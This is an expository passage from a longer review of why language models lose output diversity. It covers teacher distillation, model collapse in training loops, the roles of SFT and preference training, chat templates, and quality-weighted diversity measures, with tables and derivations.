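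Length also affects the comparison of vocabulary. The researchers fitted Heaps' law, $V(n) = K n^{\beta}$, which relates the number of different words $V$ to the length of a text $n$. The exponent $\beta$ was 0.62 for people and between 0.53 and 0.58 for the models, so human vocabulary grew faster. At a million tokens, the fitted curves give about 64,000 different words for people and 43,000 for Llama 8B. But a million tokens is nearly 13,000 human answers and only about 4,000 Llama answers, so the human text covers about three times as many requests, and therefore more subjects and names. For 13,500 answers each, the same curves give roughly 84,000 different words for Llama and 66,000 for people.

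The table shows what happened to the students. For the 70-billion-parameter student it gives the results with teachers of similar size.

| Student and source of its training answers | Original Llama's perplexity on the student's answers | Student's perplexity on human answers | Lexical diversity within answers | Lexical diversity across answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no further training | 1.30 | 8.33 | 75.1 | 55.1 |
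| 8B, Llama 8B | 1.26 | 11.04 | 73.1 | 53.7 |
| 8B, four models | 1.38 | 6.88 | 75.5 | 53.0 |
| 8B, people | 2.68 | 4.34 | 76.6 | 52.1 |
| 70B, no further training | 1.20 | 5.94 | 78.1 | 58.4 |
| 70B, Llama 70B | 1.15 | 5.86 | 75.8 | 55.1 |
| 70B, four models | 1.26 | 4.42 | 77.4 | 58.9 |
| 70B, people | 2.41 | 3.68 | 80.6 | 61.5 |

The smaller student behaved much as the argument predicts when it trained on its own model's text, in effect copying itself at a lower temperature. Its answers became slightly more predictable to the original Llama, its vocabulary within answers narrowed, and it became clearly worse at predicting what people write.

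Other results fit the argument less well. Among the four smaller students, the one trained on human text varied the least from answer to answer, and the one with no further training varied the most. Among the larger students, the human-trained one varied the most, as expected. The reversal in the smaller students may be noise, because these scores come from samples of 100 answers and the researchers tested only the scores within answers for statistical significance. A measure of difference in meaning showed no significant differences between students of either size.

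Training on text from four models also made both students better at predicting human answers than before, even though that text contained none.

The largest effect in the table is the rise in the original Llama's perplexity on the student's output after the student was trained on human text, from 1.30 to 2.68 for the smaller student. This rise shows how far the student had moved from the original model, not how varied its output had become. People's answers were much less predictable to Llama than its own (a median perplexity of 7.0 against 1.3), so the output of a student that learns to write like people will also be less predictable to Llama.

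Poor writing could also have raised the perplexity. In a separate test with harmful requests, the human-trained 8B student's answers averaged 2.79 out of 5 for quality, against 4.95 for the original model's. Llama 70B judged that test, and elsewhere in the study it almost never chose a human-written summary over a model-written one, so the low score may partly reflect a bias against human-style writing.

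Three features of the design limit what we can conclude about teachers from the experiment. The students had already gone through instruction tuning and preference training. If either stage had removed most of the variety in their output, a teacher's text could remove little more, and human text might not have restored it. The single teacher was also always a Llama, so its text was unusually familiar to the student. Adding three outside models changed both the number of teachers and their familiarity, so Schaffelder and Gatt credit the mixture as a whole rather than its diversity alone.

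Finally, the experiment measured only one answer to each test request, so it provides little evidence about output diversity. A better test would start from a base model and compare one outside teacher with people, using answers of similar length and many samples per request. Karouzos and colleagues' study of Olmo 3 does at least start from a base model and sample each request repeatedly.

A teacher's text can also differ from human text in ways that a diversity score doesn't measure. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had a model generate question-answering and story-completion datasets at seven levels of diversity, then trained three students of different sizes on each. More diverse text generally gave students a lower loss on human-written test examples. But training on human data always worked better, regardless of how diverse the generated text was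 by comparison. The generated stories also drifted further from the human ones as they became more diverse, so making a teacher's text more varied doesn't necessarily give it the variety of human writing.

### Training on the output of earlier generations

Many warnings about synthetic text come from experiments that run in a loop, with each model writing the training text for the next. In the metaphor example, suppose every round uses a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8. Rivers make up 67% of the metaphors in the first text and 74% in the second. In the third round, the temperature raises their share to 82%, which is above the top-p cutoff of 80%, so the thief is dropped and only rivers remain.

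A loop also loses answers by chance, even at a temperature of 1 with no top-p. An answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 100 samples about 37% of the time, which leaves the next model no example of it to learn from. This loss is slow, though. If each round draws 100 answers to a request and the next model copies their proportions exactly, the probability that two random answers differ falls by an average of 1% per round, or about 6% over six rounds. In a short loop, the sampling settings can matter much more than chance.

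Shumailov and colleagues named the resulting degradation "model collapse" and gave the best-known demonstration in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, over successive generations, each trained on text from the one before. Rare content disappeared first. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

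Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, measured variety directly, using a larger OPT model with 350 million parameters. They trained the first model on human text and each of the next five only on its predecessor's output, starting each time from a fresh copy of OPT. They repeated this for news summaries, scientific abstracts and stories. Variety fell from round to round, most in the more creative tasks, and it fell faster in sentence structure than in meaning.

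The models in this experiment were weak by later standards. In one example, the first model in the loop, which had trained only on human abstracts, was given the title and first sentence of a human-written abstract about translation between Chinese and Japanese. It continued with Chinese–English, Japanese–English and German–English translation. So the loop was passing on mistakes from the first round.

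Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that these loops discard the human data after the first round, whereas in practice old text stays available. They proved that if each model trains on all earlier data, human and synthetic, its error stays below a fixed limit no matter how many rounds follow.

A simple case shows why. Suppose each generation only has to estimate an average from a batch of $n$ numbers with variance $\sigma^2$, and then generates a new batch around its estimate. If every new batch replaces the old one, each round adds $\sigma^2/n$ to the variance of the estimate, which grows without limit. If the batches accumulate, the newest one is only a fraction $1/i$ of the data in round $i$, so it adds only $\sigma^2/(n i^2)$. The total can never exceed

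$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots\right) \approx 1.64\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Dohmatob and colleagues argue that collapse can occur even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic. This is compatible with the findings of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who asked whether errors grow without end, while Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether more data keeps improving a model. A model's error can stay limited even if more data no longer improves it. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) object in *Model collapse does not mean what you think* that researchers use the term for several different things, and that the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic conditions such as discarding real data.

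Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied training loops in models that already follow instructions. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, they had models write their own practice problems and trained each new model on all the data so far. They define collapse as a fall in accuracy on new problems, so their results concern ability rather than variety of expression.

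Luo and colleagues used a statistical model from educational testing that infers which skills someone has mastered from their right and wrong answers. After training on the accumulated synthetic problems, Llama 3 8B improved in some areas of school mathematics where it was already strong, such as problems about money, but got worse in some where it was weak, such as algebra and scheduling. They suggest that a model left to choose its own problems tends to write ones it can already solve. That would narrow the requests even if every answer were correct.

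Their remedy, KITE, directs the model to write problems that target its weak skills. As the model writes, KITE multiplies each token's probability by the token's rank raised to a power $\alpha$, then rescales. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would become 0.39, 0.33 and 0.27. This makes the probabilities more even, the opposite of what a low temperature does. KITE then samples several answers to each problem and scores their diversity, giving more weight to answers the model considers likely. The score is closely related to the Vendi score. KITE keeps problems with middling scores, because very similar answers suggest that the problem is too easy or that the model is confidently wrong, while very different ones suggest that the problem is too hard.

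Training on problems from the ordinary Self-Instruct method slightly raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average accuracy on four tests, from 71.1% to 71.5%. Training on human data raised it to 71.9%, and KITE raised it to 72.9%. This was far from a closed loop, though, because a stronger outside model checked the answers for every method and the training data always included the initial verified examples.

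Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, did run a closed loop. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 80 documents, trained on 40 of them and repeated this for six generations, with each model continuing from the last and no human text coming in. One version picked the 40 documents at random. Another picked those where the model had been most uncertain about the next token. A third picked the least repetitive ones, using an estimate of the text's entropy rate:

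$$\hat{H} = \frac{n \log_2 n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Lambda_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of words, and $\Lambda_i$ is the length of the shortest run of words starting at position $i$ that has not appeared earlier in the document. In "time is a river, time is a thief", the run starting at the second "time" is four words long, because it isn't new until it reaches "thief". The whole line scores about 1.7 bits per word, while eight different words would score 3.

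By the sixth generation, models trained on the least repetitive documents produced 42% more distinct three-word sequences than those trained on random documents, and used a 30% larger vocabulary. Selecting documents by the model's uncertainty made no significant difference. Selecting the least repetitive documents slowed the decline in entropy but did not stop it.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The filter selects for low repetition within a document, and most of the reported improvements are in closely related measures. The filter would also favour a random string of words, and it can't detect when 40 documents make the same point in different words. Mitchell ran one chain of models per condition, so the significance tests reflect differences between documents rather than between repeated runs of the loop.

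Something like a loop has also occurred in a commercial product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, a habit that began with a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality. In an audit, that reward tended to favour answers that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

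Goblins also became more common in answers without the Nerdy instructions, and OpenAI later found many examples of them in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which training rewards a habit, the habit appears more often in the model's answers, and some of those answers become SFT data for further training. However, the habit had already spread beyond the Nerdy personality during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI does not say how much the SFT data added. The case shows how a teacher's verbal habit can get into a student's training text, but not how strongly the text alone passes it on.

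### Why one pass differs from a loop

Most chat assistants that learn from a teacher do so in a single pass, so the sampling settings narrow the training text only once, rather than repeatedly as in a closed loop. In the metaphor example, a third of the metaphors in the first text still use a thief, and it takes three rounds to remove them all.

The student also usually starts from a base model trained on an enormous amount of human writing. This partly serves the same purpose as keeping the human data in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments, because a metaphor missing from the teacher's answers may still be in the base model. In a loop like Mitchell's, where each model continues from the last, a little more of that knowledge can be lost in every round.

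A teacher can supply things the student never had, but the student's own output can't. This may be why text from four models improved the Llama students' predictions of human answers, while the smaller student's own text made them worse.

The difference is smaller across the industry. A student model can later become a teacher, and developers reuse old requests and answers for years. But they also keep adding new base models and new human requests, so the process resembles the loops that accumulate data more than those that replace it.

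We therefore can't use the size of a decline over six or nine generations to measure how much one teacher narrows one student. The closest comparison within such a loop is between the first model, which trains on human text, and the second, which trains on the first model's output. But in the experiment by Guo and colleagues, both began as the same small OPT model, so even that step resembles a model copying itself more than a student learning from a stronger teacher.

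## The case that pretraining or preference training narrows the student

If a teacher's text narrows its student, training on different text should change the result. Two rival explanations predict a smaller benefit from changing the text. One is that the base model already favors a narrow range of answers and instruction tuning only brings this out. The other is that most of the narrowing happens later, when preference training rewards the answers people like best.

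### How similar answers are after each stage

Fortier and colleagues argue for the first explanation. They took four models from the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 families and tested the version saved after each stage of training. They had every version answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The table shows the average cosine similarity between answers to the same request.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks |
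|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

The answers were already similar after SFT, and the requests that produced the most repetitive answers at that point mostly still did at the end. Fortier and colleagues conclude that convergence comes before preference training.

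The numbers support this better for Olmo 3 than for Tülu 3. Answers to the same request typically score about 0.7 even when their ideas differ, and the Tülu models' answers scored barely above that after SFT. DPO then removed about a third of the remaining distance between their answers, compared with about 15% for the Olmo models. The table also leaves out the base models, which need different prompts, so it can't show how much variety SFT had already removed.

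### Adding metaphors to the training data

To see what SFT contributes, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.1 8B on 950 examples from LIMA, a small instruction dataset that contains no metaphors. They added 30 metaphors, written by Anthropic's Claude, to teach it the form "X is a Y". None of the 30 was about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used an image likely to influence them. The tuned model still had a clear favourite image for four of the topics, such as a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia, which it can't have learned from the added metaphors.

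In further runs, they added one metaphor for each topic. When the metaphor used the model's most common image for that topic, the image then appeared in 48% to 92% of answers, depending on the topic. An image that had ranked sixth appeared in only 1% to 12%. The model did not adopt food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich, even after 14 passes through the data.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify a preference but can't introduce one. Their results seem to support a weaker claim, because SFT did introduce a preference for the sandwich once the data contained five to seven copies of it. They reply that even one copy is a generous test, since assistants converge on many answers that never appear in their tuning data.

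That is a good argument against simple memorization, but a teacher could also influence a student through many related examples. A teacher that often uses water images for time might also use them for grief, money and memory. The experiment changed only a handful of examples, so it doesn't test this kind of influence, as Fortier and colleagues acknowledge.

One result in their appendix suggests that tuning data can weaken a preference without replacing it. They repeated the test with full fine-tuning, which updates all the model's weights. Again the food images never appeared, but the previously common images appeared less often. Photographs fell from 79% of the nostalgia metaphors to 32%, and rivers from 57% of the time metaphors to 39%. With 100 samples per topic, sampling error is unlikely to explain the fall in photographs, although chance differences between training runs might.

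There is also some evidence that tuning data can introduce a habit. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. That is far more repetition than Fortier and colleagues tried. Confirming the cause would require removing the stories and retraining the model.

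SFT doesn't always make a model less varied than the text it is meant to match, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can start out less or more varied than that text, and that fine-tuning can bring them closer to it in either case.

### Base models prompted to sound like assistants

The most direct evidence for a preference from pretraining comes from models with no post-training. Fortier and colleagues had three base models continue the words "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". The images varied widely, from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same words, the answers became much more alike. The table gives the most common image for each topic and its share of 100 samples.

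| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

Time is again an extreme case. For the other topics, the most common image usually made up less than half of the answers, although some of the alternatives were closely related, such as lights and candles for hope.

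A base model's favourite image can also differ from the finished assistant's. The Olmo 3 7B base model favoured the thief, but Fortier and colleagues print one sample answer each from its SFT, DPO and final versions, and all three use a river. This is weak evidence, because there are only three samples and the prompts were worded differently. But Llama's favourite image for language also changed, from a bridge in the base model to a map after the LIMA fine-tuning. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model holds several competing associations and that different prompts or tuning data bring out different ones.

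Another of their tests supports this. They showed the Llama base model three metaphors on other topics before asking for one about time. After three well-known metaphors, 82% of its answers used a river. After three less conventional ones, only 27% did, and most of the rest were spread over 26 other images. So Llama hadn't lost the ability to write varied metaphors, and its preference for rivers depended heavily on how conventional the examples were.

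Tuning data might have a similar effect on a larger scale. If a teacher's answers are full of familiar phrases, training on them could make the student use common patterns it learned in pretraining more often. No experiment described here tests this.

The base-model results cover only five metaphor topics, and the fine-tuning experiments used one base model. It also isn't clear what in pretraining creates the preferences. In a preliminary check, Fortier and colleagues found that frequency in the pretraining text doesn't by itself predict what a model will converge on.

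### Base models that have already read chatbots

Another problem with using these models to represent pretraining on human text is that all three date from 2024 or later, when the web already contained a lot of text written by chatbots. Some developers also add instruction data before SFT begins. Qwen's developers used earlier Qwen models to write part of Qwen3's pretraining text, including instructions and question-answer pairs, and a late stage of Olmo 3's pretraining included instruction data.

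A base model that has read many chatbot answers may treat "Sure! Happy to help." as a sign that another chatbot answer will follow. Its choice of a river or a thief would then partly reflect what chatbots tend to write. Qwen3 needed the least prompting to converge, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that it may have seen more assistant-style text in pretraining. If so, the narrowing would still come from other models' writing, but through pretraining instead of SFT.

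The test with three well-known metaphors partly answers this objection, because its prompts contained nothing that sounded like an assistant and Llama still produced a river metaphor 82% of the time. A better test would give all the prompts to a base model trained before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If that model's metaphors also converged on rivers and thieves, chatbot text couldn't be the main cause.

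### What preference training aims for

The second explanation doesn't depend on what the base model has read. RLHF raises the average score $r(y)$ that the reward model gives to an answer $y$, while penalizing drift from the model that entered this stage, called the reference model. If $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives the reference model's probabilities and $\pi$ the new model's, the quantity to maximize is

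$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence from the previous section, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best possible model, we can define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the first formula gives

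$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, the best model is $\pi^*$. The probability it gives each answer is proportional to the old probability times an exponential function of the answer's reward. DPO trains toward the same optimum.

Suppose the reference model chooses among three metaphors, with a probability of 0.5 for a river, 0.3 for a thief and 0.2 for a sculptor. If all three get the same reward, the probabilities stay the same. If the river's reward is 0.1 higher than the others', its probability rises to 0.73 when $\beta$ is 0.1, and to 0.99 when $\beta$ is 0.02. A slight preference among raters can therefore remove nearly all the variety.

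GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that common settings can lead to this result even with perfect training. With $\beta$ at 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, and two answers that start out equally likely, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. When two answers earn equal rewards, as two correct solutions to a mathematics problem usually do, training leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, so a correct but unusual solution stays rare relative to the common one, however weak the penalty is.

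*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that the penalty prevents collapse. If the reference model gives every answer some probability, the optimum does too. This is true, but an answer that is $10^{43}$ times less likely than its rival will never appear in practice.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the penalty only counteracts it. According to the RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty to help the models learn. Without the penalty, a model that maximizes average reward never gives an answer that scores even slightly below the maximum.

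### A preference for typical text

The formula shows how training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in probability, but it doesn't say why raters would score a river above an equally good sculptor. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people prefer familiar text, which is easier to read and take in. They call this "typicality bias". They model it by splitting the reward into an answer's real merit and a bonus for being likely under the reference model:

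$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

A positive $\alpha$ means that raters favour typical answers. Since $\exp\big((\alpha/\beta) \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$ is just $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$, putting this reward into the earlier formula gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

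Among answers of equal merit, this has the same effect as sampling whole answers at a temperature of $1/\gamma$. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is 2, and training squares the probabilities of the three metaphors and rescales them:

$$(0.5,\ 0.3,\ 0.2) \;\to\; (0.66,\ 0.24,\ 0.11)$$

Here the bias makes the model favour the river more strongly even though nobody thinks it is the better metaphor.

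Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings. The answer that was more predictable under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 using one base model to measure predictability and 0.65 using another.

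They also examined four other preference datasets with five base models. The preferred answer was the more predictable one in about 54% to 62% of pairs. GPT-4 had labelled one of these datasets, so the tendency is not limited to human raters.

This is good evidence that raters favour predictable answers, but it is less clear that they do so regardless of merit. Equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and a clearer answer may also be more predictable. The four other datasets mostly lacked separate correctness ratings, so raters may have preferred some of those answers because they were correct.

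The estimates also can't go straight into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If all answers are $T$ tokens long, the exponent becomes $1 + \alpha/(\beta T)$. With $\alpha$ at 0.57 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the exponent is 1.57 for a ten-token metaphor but only 1.03 for a 200-token answer. With these values, the bias could strongly affect one-line answers but would have little effect on essays unless the penalty was much weaker.

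The mechanism also amplifies preferences left by the earlier stages. In the previous section's example, a teacher's text contained 67% rivers and 33% thieves. If a student copied those proportions and preference training then squared the ratio between them, rivers would rise to 80%. A preference from pretraining would grow in the same way. So evidence that preference training narrows a model doesn't show that the earlier stages were harmless.

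### How much each stage removes

In Kirk and colleagues' 2023 study, RLHF reduced variety but helped models handle unfamiliar inputs better than SFT did. The study used early models, but later studies have confirmed that preference training reduces variety. Their findings differ on how much variety models had already lost before preference training.

In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) compared five small base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The models wrote stories from 53 Reddit writing prompts, each with 50 human-written stories for comparison. Because base models often produce something other than a story, each model continued from the first 20 tokens of a human story. All five tuned models wrote less varied stories than their base versions on every measure, including the Vendi score.

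Peeperkorn and colleagues also tested the versions of two models, OLMo and OLMo 2, saved between training stages. SFT and DPO both reduced variety, but DPO had a much stronger effect on how many of the human stories resembled any of the model's. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks changed little, as Fortier and colleagues also found. This makes sense, because rewards for correct mathematics don't directly favor one story over another.

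The different openings probably made the stories look more varied than identical prompts would have. But the base and tuned models received the same openings, so the comparison between them is fairer than one that uses a different kind of prompt for each.

A test by Zhang and colleagues suggests a larger role for SFT. They had the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model continue poems and measured the mean embedding distance between its answers. The distance was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT, and 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the total loss came during SFT, before the model had trained on any preference data, so typicality bias in that data can't explain that part of the loss.

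*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study by Liu that found the opposite pattern, in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After preference training, all the answers to a given question had essentially the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. But many factual questions have only one right answer, so agreement on those may be an improvement.

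The studies used different models, tasks, measures and SFT data, and any of these could explain the disagreement. If one SFT dataset is more repetitive than another, training on it will remove more variety and leave less for DPO to remove. Karouzos and colleagues followed Olmo 3 from its base model through several versions of post-training, which allows a more careful comparison of the stages.

### The effect of the chat template

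Variety also depends on the chat template, the set of markers that chat software puts around each message. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) tested five instruction-tuned models on nine tasks, with and without the template. Answers were more varied without it in 41 of 45 comparisons. For one set of short stories, removing the template doubled the mean embedding distance between Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers, from 0.19 to 0.38.

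In another test, Yun and colleagues asked for a random news item 1,024 times. With the full template, the headlines were overwhelmingly about science. Without it, they also covered subjects such as sport, health and politics. Replacing the usual markers with meaningless ones, or with plain labels for the user and the assistant, increased variety only a little. Raising the temperature increased variety less with the template than without it.

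One of the five models was a version of Tülu 3 that had gone through SFT but not preference training. Its answers also became less varied with the template on eight of the nine tasks, so preference training isn't necessary for the effect. However, its templated answers were more varied than those of the other four models on every task. This is consistent with preference training removing further variety, although the models differed in many other ways.

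Some of the variety that returns without the template comes with worse performance. When Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the template and then left the template out at test time, the model's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 39% to 24%, slightly below the base model's 26%. Its instruction-following score also fell to about the base model's level. Removing the template may therefore restore variety by partly undoing the tuning.

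Training without the template from the start worked better. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on the same data with all the chat formatting removed. It gave more varied answers than the model that used the template throughout on eight of the nine tasks. It was also slightly better at mathematics and following instructions, but worse at writing code. Both models learned from the same answers, so the teacher's text can't explain the difference in variety.

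Asking for a particular output format can also make different models' answers more alike. Parikh gave 44 models 31 requests with many possible answers, and asked for replies in JSON, a format for structured data. For the request to pick a word, the most common answer rose from 41% of the replies to 64%, and the number of different answers fell from 52 to 36. Only six models changed significantly when tested individually, but all six moved towards the most common answers.

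## The case that the lost variety is mostly error

Much of the variety a model loses in training may not have been worth having, although the explanations so far assume it was. Given a question, a base model may answer wrongly, go off topic or continue with a second question. These failures make its answers more varied, so training that removes them lowers any diversity score that ignores quality. On this view, a student trained on a teacher's text becomes more uniform mainly because it makes fewer mistakes.

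Suppose we ask a base model ten times to name a Spanish-speaking country and get ten different answers. Four are correct (Spain, Mexico, Peru and Cuba), three name the wrong country, such as Brazil, and three don't name a country at all. A tuned model gives ten correct answers, five of them Spain and five Mexico. The number of distinct answers has fallen from ten to two, and the number of distinct correct answers from four to two. Six of the eight answers that disappeared were errors, so the lost variety was mostly error, though half of the distinct correct answers disappeared too.

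Changing the sampling settings can't easily separate the good variety from the bad. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes evidence that a language model puts most of its probability on a few valid tokens, followed by a long tail that mixes valid and invalid ones. In our example, a temperature high enough for the model to produce "Peru" may also let it produce "Brazil".

If the lost variety is mostly error, the number of different good answers should stay about the same or rise after tuning. A tuned model's answer should contain most of the useful things the base model would have said. Tuning should remove little variety from answers to requests such as the time metaphor, where few answers are wrong. The view would be weaker if tuned models' good answers were also more repetitive, or if repeated sampling from a base model produced correct answers that the tuned model never gave.

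### Several views in one long answer

A model can offer variety across many answers or within a single one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives answers in the same proportions as some population would, and Overton pluralistic if it presents the whole range of reasonable answers. If 60% of the population would answer yes to a question, the first kind of model says yes in about 60 of 100 conversations. The second explains both sides in all 100, so its answers look alike, but each reader sees both views.

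Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that tuning moves models from the first kind of variety to the second. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its tuned version, Llama 2 Chat, on 434 contested yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones, with five answers to each. On the contested questions, the vocabulary overlap between a model's answers to the same question was 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for Chat. Chat's answers were about eleven times as long, and GPT-4 rated their helpfulness 4.8 out of 5, compared with 2.2 for the base model's.

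To check whether Chat had lost useful information, Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 judge how much of each base answer a Chat answer covered, and how helpful the base answer was. On the open-ended questions, base answers with a lot of content missing from Chat's tended to be unhelpful, and the helpful ones mostly overlapped with Chat's. In a second test, GPT-4 classified answers to the contested questions as yes, no or both. The base model's answers usually took one side. Chat's presented both sides much more often, and their position varied less from one answer to the next.

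The first test could miss real losses because GPT-4 rates whole answers. If a rambling base answer contains one good and unusual idea, GPT-4 may rate the answer unhelpful, and losing that idea then looks harmless. Five samples will also miss most rare ideas. An idea that appears in 2% of answers has only about a 10% chance of appearing in five samples.

The second test shows that Chat mentions both sides, but not how many of the arguments on each side it includes. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing a model's perspectives, $O_M$, with a set that people support or consider defensible, $O_H$:

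$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_H|}, \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_M|}$$

If people hold eight defensible views and an answer gives two of them and nothing else, its validity is 1 but its coverage is 0.25. Lake and colleagues would still count the answer as "both" if the two views were on opposite sides. They compared Chat with its base model rather than with people, and they point out that their analysis can't detect perspectives the base model lacks.

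They also tested whether a base model could imitate its tuned version without further training, by prompting it with examples of Chat's answers and a summary of Chat's answer to the question. On the open-ended questions, the closest of five base answers overlapped with Chat's answer by 0.33 on average, nearly the same as the overlap between two Chat answers (0.34). This fits the idea that tuning selects from answers the base model could already produce. The test was generous, though, because the prompt summarized the answer to be imitated and only the closest of the five attempts counted.

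A model can make up for giving everyone the same answer to a contested question by including several views in it. This doesn't work for jokes or short stories, because a longer story doesn't provide the variety that different stories would.

### Counting only good answers

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) propose effective semantic diversity, a measure that counts differences only between answers of adequate quality. They tested base, SFT and preference-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 on 108 programming tasks and 100 creative writing prompts.

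For each programming task, they sampled 32 programs and ran them on the same test inputs. A program was valid if it returned a result for every input without an error, and two programs counted as different if their results differed on any input. The score is the number of different valid programs divided by 32. By the same method, the base model in our example would score 0.4 and the tuned model 0.2.

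Tuned models of every kind scored higher than base models. Models trained with reinforcement learning also scored higher than SFT models, while the difference between DPO and SFT was not statistically significant. Shypula and colleagues found that the preference-trained models had higher overall scores because many more of their programs ran, but among valid programs, these models repeated themselves more than the SFT models.

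Programs could easily count as "valid" because the tasks described the format of the input, such as up to 30 sets of four numbers, but not what to compute. A program that ignored its input and always returned 7 would be valid, and would count as different from one that always returned 8.

For creative writing, GPT-4.1 mini rated the quality $V$ of each story from 0 to 1 and the similarity $S$ of pairs of stories. The effective difference between stories $a$ and $b$ was

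$$d(a,b) = V(a)\,V(b)\,\big(1 - S(a,b)\big)$$

The table gives scores out of 100 for Llama 3.1 8B when the prompt contained no examples. The tuned versions are from the Tülu 3 family.

| Version | Quality | Difference, ignoring quality | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32 | 70 | 9.9 |
| After SFT | 59 | 60 | 19.8 |
| After DPO | 89 | 31 | 18.1 |

SFT doubled effective diversity. DPO then halved the difference between stories, but the stories were so much better that effective diversity hardly changed. Quality has a lot of weight in the formula because the quality of both stories enters the product. Raising quality from 59 to 89 multiplies effective diversity by about 2.3 even if the stories become no more different.

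Shypula and colleagues conclude that preference-trained models have greater effective diversity than SFT models in both writing and code. Their statistical summary shows a large advantage for DPO in writing, but their scores for individual models don't. Across four pairs of Tülu models and three kinds of prompt, DPO raised effective diversity in six of the twelve comparisons and lowered it in the other six, leaving the average unchanged at 16.9. SFT's gain over the base model is much clearer.

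### How the number of samples changes the result

Which model offers more good answers also depends on how many times one asks. If a model gives correct answer $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected number of different correct answers in $k$ attempts is

$$\sum_i \big(1 - (1-p_i)^k\big)$$

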